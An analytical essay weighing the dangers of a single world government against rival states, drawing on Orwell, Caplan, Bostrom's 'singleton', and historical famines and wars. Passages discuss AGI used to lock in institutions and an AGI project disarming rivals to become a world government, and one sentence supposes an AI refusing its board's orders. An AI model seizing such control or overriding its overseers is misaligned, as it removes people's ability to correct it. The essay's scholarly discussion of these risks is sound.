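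Orwell thought these states would probably agree tacitly not to use the bomb on one another and would use it only to threaten people who could not retaliate. This collusion among rivals would harm everyone they ruled. He expected it to end large wars and bring an indefinite "peace that is no peace" (Oxford University Press, 2015). It would also produce slave empires that were "horribly stable", a phrase Freedman quotes.

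A book within Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) lists four ways a ruling group can fall: foreigners conquer it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, a strong and discontented middle group emerges, or it loses the will to rule. The novel's three rival superstates guard against all four, and they "prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn". No two of them together can conquer the third. Their constant border war uses up goods that might have made people comfortable enough to think for themselves, and it gives every ruler an enemy to blame. Citizens never meet foreigners, so they don't learn that the enemy lives as they do.

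The three rival states in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* show how a network might be stable, but their stability depends on all three being equally bad. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for over 40 years without fighting each other directly, much as Orwell had predicted. Yet the Soviet Union collapsed, partly because its citizens and officials could see that people in the West lived better.

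Orwell did not always believe that the power he described would be permanent. In 1946 he criticised the American writer James Burnham for expecting an everlasting slave empire, which Orwell thought would not last because "slavery is no longer a stable basis for human society" (quoted by a reader in a discussion on Econlib).

### A world with nowhere outside it

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan agrees that Orwell's three superstates could last, but he thinks a single world government would be worse. He starts by observing that Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their subjects starved, and that both ruled until they died. Their successors then relaxed the system, because many senior officials had seen that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and had stopped believing in what they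 were doing.

A totalitarian state can keep its officials loyal by sealing itself off, but it then misses foreign ideas and falls behind. Eventually its neighbours may be strong enough to remove it at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian world government could stagnate for ever, because it would have no neighbours to overtake it or show its officials anything better. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could not "vote with their feet" against a world government's policies.

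A reader responding to Caplan's own summary on Econlib (2005) objected that a world government would also lack a foreign enemy, which would-be dictators use to justify extraordinary powers. Orwell's superstates needed one another for that reason. A regime with no outside world is therefore safer from invasion and unfavourable comparisons, but it cannot blame hardship on a foreign enemy.

History offers a few partial tests, with conflicting results. The Qin state conquered the last of its Chinese rivals in 221 BC, after more than two centuries of war. Rebels destroyed it within 15 years, although no comparable state remained to challenge it. The Han dynasty then ruled much the same territory for about four centuries, with one interruption. Japan's Tokugawa rulers, largely cut off from the world, lasted more than 250 years. North Korea poses a different problem for Caplan's argument. The Kim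 family has passed power from father to son twice, beside a far richer South Korea, and its nuclear weapons now make it very dangerous for anyone to remove the family from power.

Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). His estimate was 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and 0.1% if it does not fall. Much of that difference follows from the definition of a world government, since nobody can govern the whole world while it has as many countries as it does now. Together, the 5% and the 25% imply that he thought a single world state at most 20% likely. He admits that his estimates are guesswork.

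Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-edited the book, suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's separate countries do. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but he worried about what it might become.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could even arise from a moral code whose followers favour one another, because everybody else would then have a reason to adopt the code. Separate governments that all enforced such a code would still be a network of rivals in other matters, so a singleton need not be a single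 organisation.

Bostrom argues that a singleton could stop arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off, but its failure would affect everyone. When one state among many goes bad, competitors can overtake it, other states can intervene, some of its people can emigrate, foreign technology can gradually reach it, and better-run societies can inspire reform. None of these would limit the damage from a bad singleton. He thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, and that surveillance and mind control might then let it last for ever.

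### Lock-in by agreement

Past regimes changed partly because rulers aged and their successors wanted something else. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could remove this cause of change. A machine does not die of old age, and engineers can copy its goals exactly. AI systems with those goals could then run and guard an institution for millions of years, or perhaps far longer.

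Copying works because independent errors rarely coincide. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a rule, and each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in the same way before the next check. If the institution follows the majority, the rule is lost only when at least two copies fail, which happens about once in 3,400 checks. With seven copies, the rule is lost about once in three million checks.

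Setting up such an institution doesn't require a conqueror. Finnveden and colleagues argue that most of the world's economic and military powers could jointly create one and give it the means to defend itself. Suppose three powers each control a third of the world, and each has a one in three chance of winning a war for all of it. If the war would destroy a fifth of everything, each power would get about 27% of the world on average by fighting, and 33% by keeping its share. All three would prefer to make the present division permanent, and they could do so without asking the people they rule. The institution that enforced the agreement would be a single organisation in the matters the agreement covered, even if the three powers remained rivals in everything else.

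The argument is about what might become possible, and no historical case tests it. Error correction can preserve the text of a rule much more reliably than it can preserve its meaning or keep a machine following it in unforeseen circumstances. Holden Karnofsky made lock-in part of his argument that this may be the most important century, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

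In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which he describes as work in progress, the philosopher William MacAskill considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government without setting out to. The project's board would decide what its AI was for. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the project might be able to automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a competitor. This is less likely if a private company runs the project, because its own government could take control first.

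MacAskill thinks it better for several democratic governments to share control, because the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. He also wants the arrangement to expire after a fixed period, as the first agreement behind the satellite organisation Intelsat did, so that its members must negotiate a new one.

The time limit on Intelsat's agreement protected its members because none of them depended on Intelsat for survival. A government that had helped build the only superintelligence might have no alternative to it when the agreement ran out. The time limit would protect that government only if it could still stop the project, or if the AI would refuse to work for a board that ignored the limit.

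MacAskill argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people adds much more moral diversity than extending the coalition to all eight billion. That may be right about the values that would shape the distant future, but it is less reassuring to people in countries outside the coalition, who would live under the project's power without a vote. He does want the project to give outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, partly because frightened governments might otherwise steal the AI or attack the project.

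### Famine under one authority

China's Great Leap Forward shows how much harm one authority can do when nobody can correct it. In 1958 Mao's government merged farms into huge communes, and local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but the real harvest was about 200 million. A quota of a quarter of the announced harvest would take nearly half of the real one. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against people who shared his doubts, and the worst of the famine followed.

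Estimates of the deaths range from about 15 million to more than 45 million, and Caplan uses 30 million. He thinks totalitarian governments are especially bad at foreseeing disasters, because reporting bad news looks like dissent. But he says they can be very effective once they take a problem seriously, as Stalin's was in building a nuclear bomb.

Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, found that rural death rates during the famine were higher where people produced more food per head, unlike in ordinary years. They attribute this pattern, which bad weather alone would not have produced, largely to the state's system for taking grain, which demanded more from productive regions and could not adjust when a harvest fell short.

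The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. A free press tells the government that people are starving, and elections and opposition parties give it a reason to act. Since independence, India has had several severe droughts but no famine on the scale of Bengal's in 1943, which killed two to three million people under British rule.

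In *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009), Olivier Rubin challenges Sen's claim that functioning democracies prevent famine, citing deadly food crises under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders can reply that these democracies were not functioning properly, but if any famine is taken as proof of that, no evidence could count against him. Alex de Waal argued in *Famine Crimes* (1997) that elections and newspapers do not prevent famine unless the public treats it as a political scandal.

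Sen also pointed out that a free press is much better at exposing a sudden disaster than at ending hunger that kills people every year. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate exceeded China's by enough to cause more extra deaths every eight years than the whole Chinese famine had.

Sen's argument supports separate organisations that can embarrass or replace a government, but it gives little support to a network of rival dictatorships that each censor their own newspapers. Dividing the world among several governments does not by itself reduce the average number of deaths. Suppose any government has a 1% chance each year of adopting a policy that kills 5% of its people. Five governments that each rule a fifth of the world would make this mistake five times as often as one world government, but each mistake would kill a fifth as many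 people.

The average falls only if other governments learn from the disaster or help to end it. Governments do not always learn, and Mao's collectivised farming even though this had contributed to a Soviet famine that killed millions in 1932 and 1933. When China had its own famine, other countries did eventually help, and in 1961 it began to buy large amounts of wheat from Canada and Australia. A single world government could not have done this if the whole world were starving, because there would have been nobody outside to buy from.

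### Wars between rivals

The First World War killed between 15 and 20 million people, and the Second killed about 70 million, or around 3% of everyone alive. A single world government would have no foreign powers to fight, but it could still face a civil war. The Taiping rebellion of 1850 to 1864 was fought within the Chinese empire and probably killed more people than the First World War.

The victims of war and the victims of governments are hard to compare because many people belong in both groups. Caplan cites an estimate that the Nazis killed 25 million civilians, and notes that they committed most of their atrocities against people in countries they occupied. A single organisation committed those murders, but it reached most of the victims by defeating its rivals. Other rivals then ended the killing by defeating Germany. Caplan's total for all totalitarian governments is over 100 million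 civilian deaths. He takes several of his figures from *The Black Book of Communism*, and two of that book's contributors publicly disputed its total for communist regimes.

The great powers have not fought one another on that scale since 1945, but this may be luck. Aaron Clauset found in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) that the peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change from the earlier pattern. Wars vary so much in size that long quiet periods occur by chance, and the next war may be far worse than any before it. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, because soot in the atmosphere would ruin harvests. The estimate depends on how much soot would rise and how the survivors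 would share food, but even a tenth of that toll would exceed that of any war or famine in history.

Even a small yearly risk of such a war would be intolerable over a long period. At 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one war in a century would be 39%. Orwell's superstates escape this problem only because he supposed their agreement not to use the bomb would hold. A network would have to keep the risk well below 0.1% a year to be likely to last a thousand years.

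Replacing rivals with one world government could cause the war it was meant to prevent. Bostrom warns that forcing a singleton on powerful opponents would be risky, and Forethought expects governments outside a leading AGI project to consider drastic action, including military strikes. A country that expects to fall permanently under another's control may see war as its last chance to avoid it.

### Comparing the two on each part of danger

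On all four parts of danger, the historical evidence is better for single states than for anything that would cover the whole world.

| Part of danger | Single organisation | Network of rivals | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Dictatorships have been common within countries | Rival powers already divide the world | How likely a world state is, and how likely the rivals are to become equally oppressive |
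| Reach | The largest states rule about 1.4 billion people each | The rivals together already reach nearly everyone | Whether either form could control everyone closely |
| Treatment | Famine and mass killing with little correction from inside | War, as well as whatever each rival does at home | Nuclear war, or a world famine without outside help |
| Duration | 9 to 23 years on average for the main types of dictatorship | About five years for a cartel, but centuries for a system of rival states | Anything lasting thousands of years |

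A world government could be dangerous even if it were improbable, because it would reach everyone and might last for a very long time. A network of rival states starts out more likely and with wider reach, because many states already watch and restrict their people, but nothing yet suggests that all of them will become as oppressive as Orwell imagined. People can take refuge in any state that stays free and admits outsiders, but if there is none, having many rivals protects them far less.

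Guesses about how likely a regime is to become permanent can easily outweigh all the historical data. A 5% chance of a thousand years of totalitarian rule works out to an expected 50 years, about twice the life of a typical single-party regime. At 0.5%, the expected length is five years, about the life of an average cartel. Nobody has good enough evidence to say which probability is closer to the truth.
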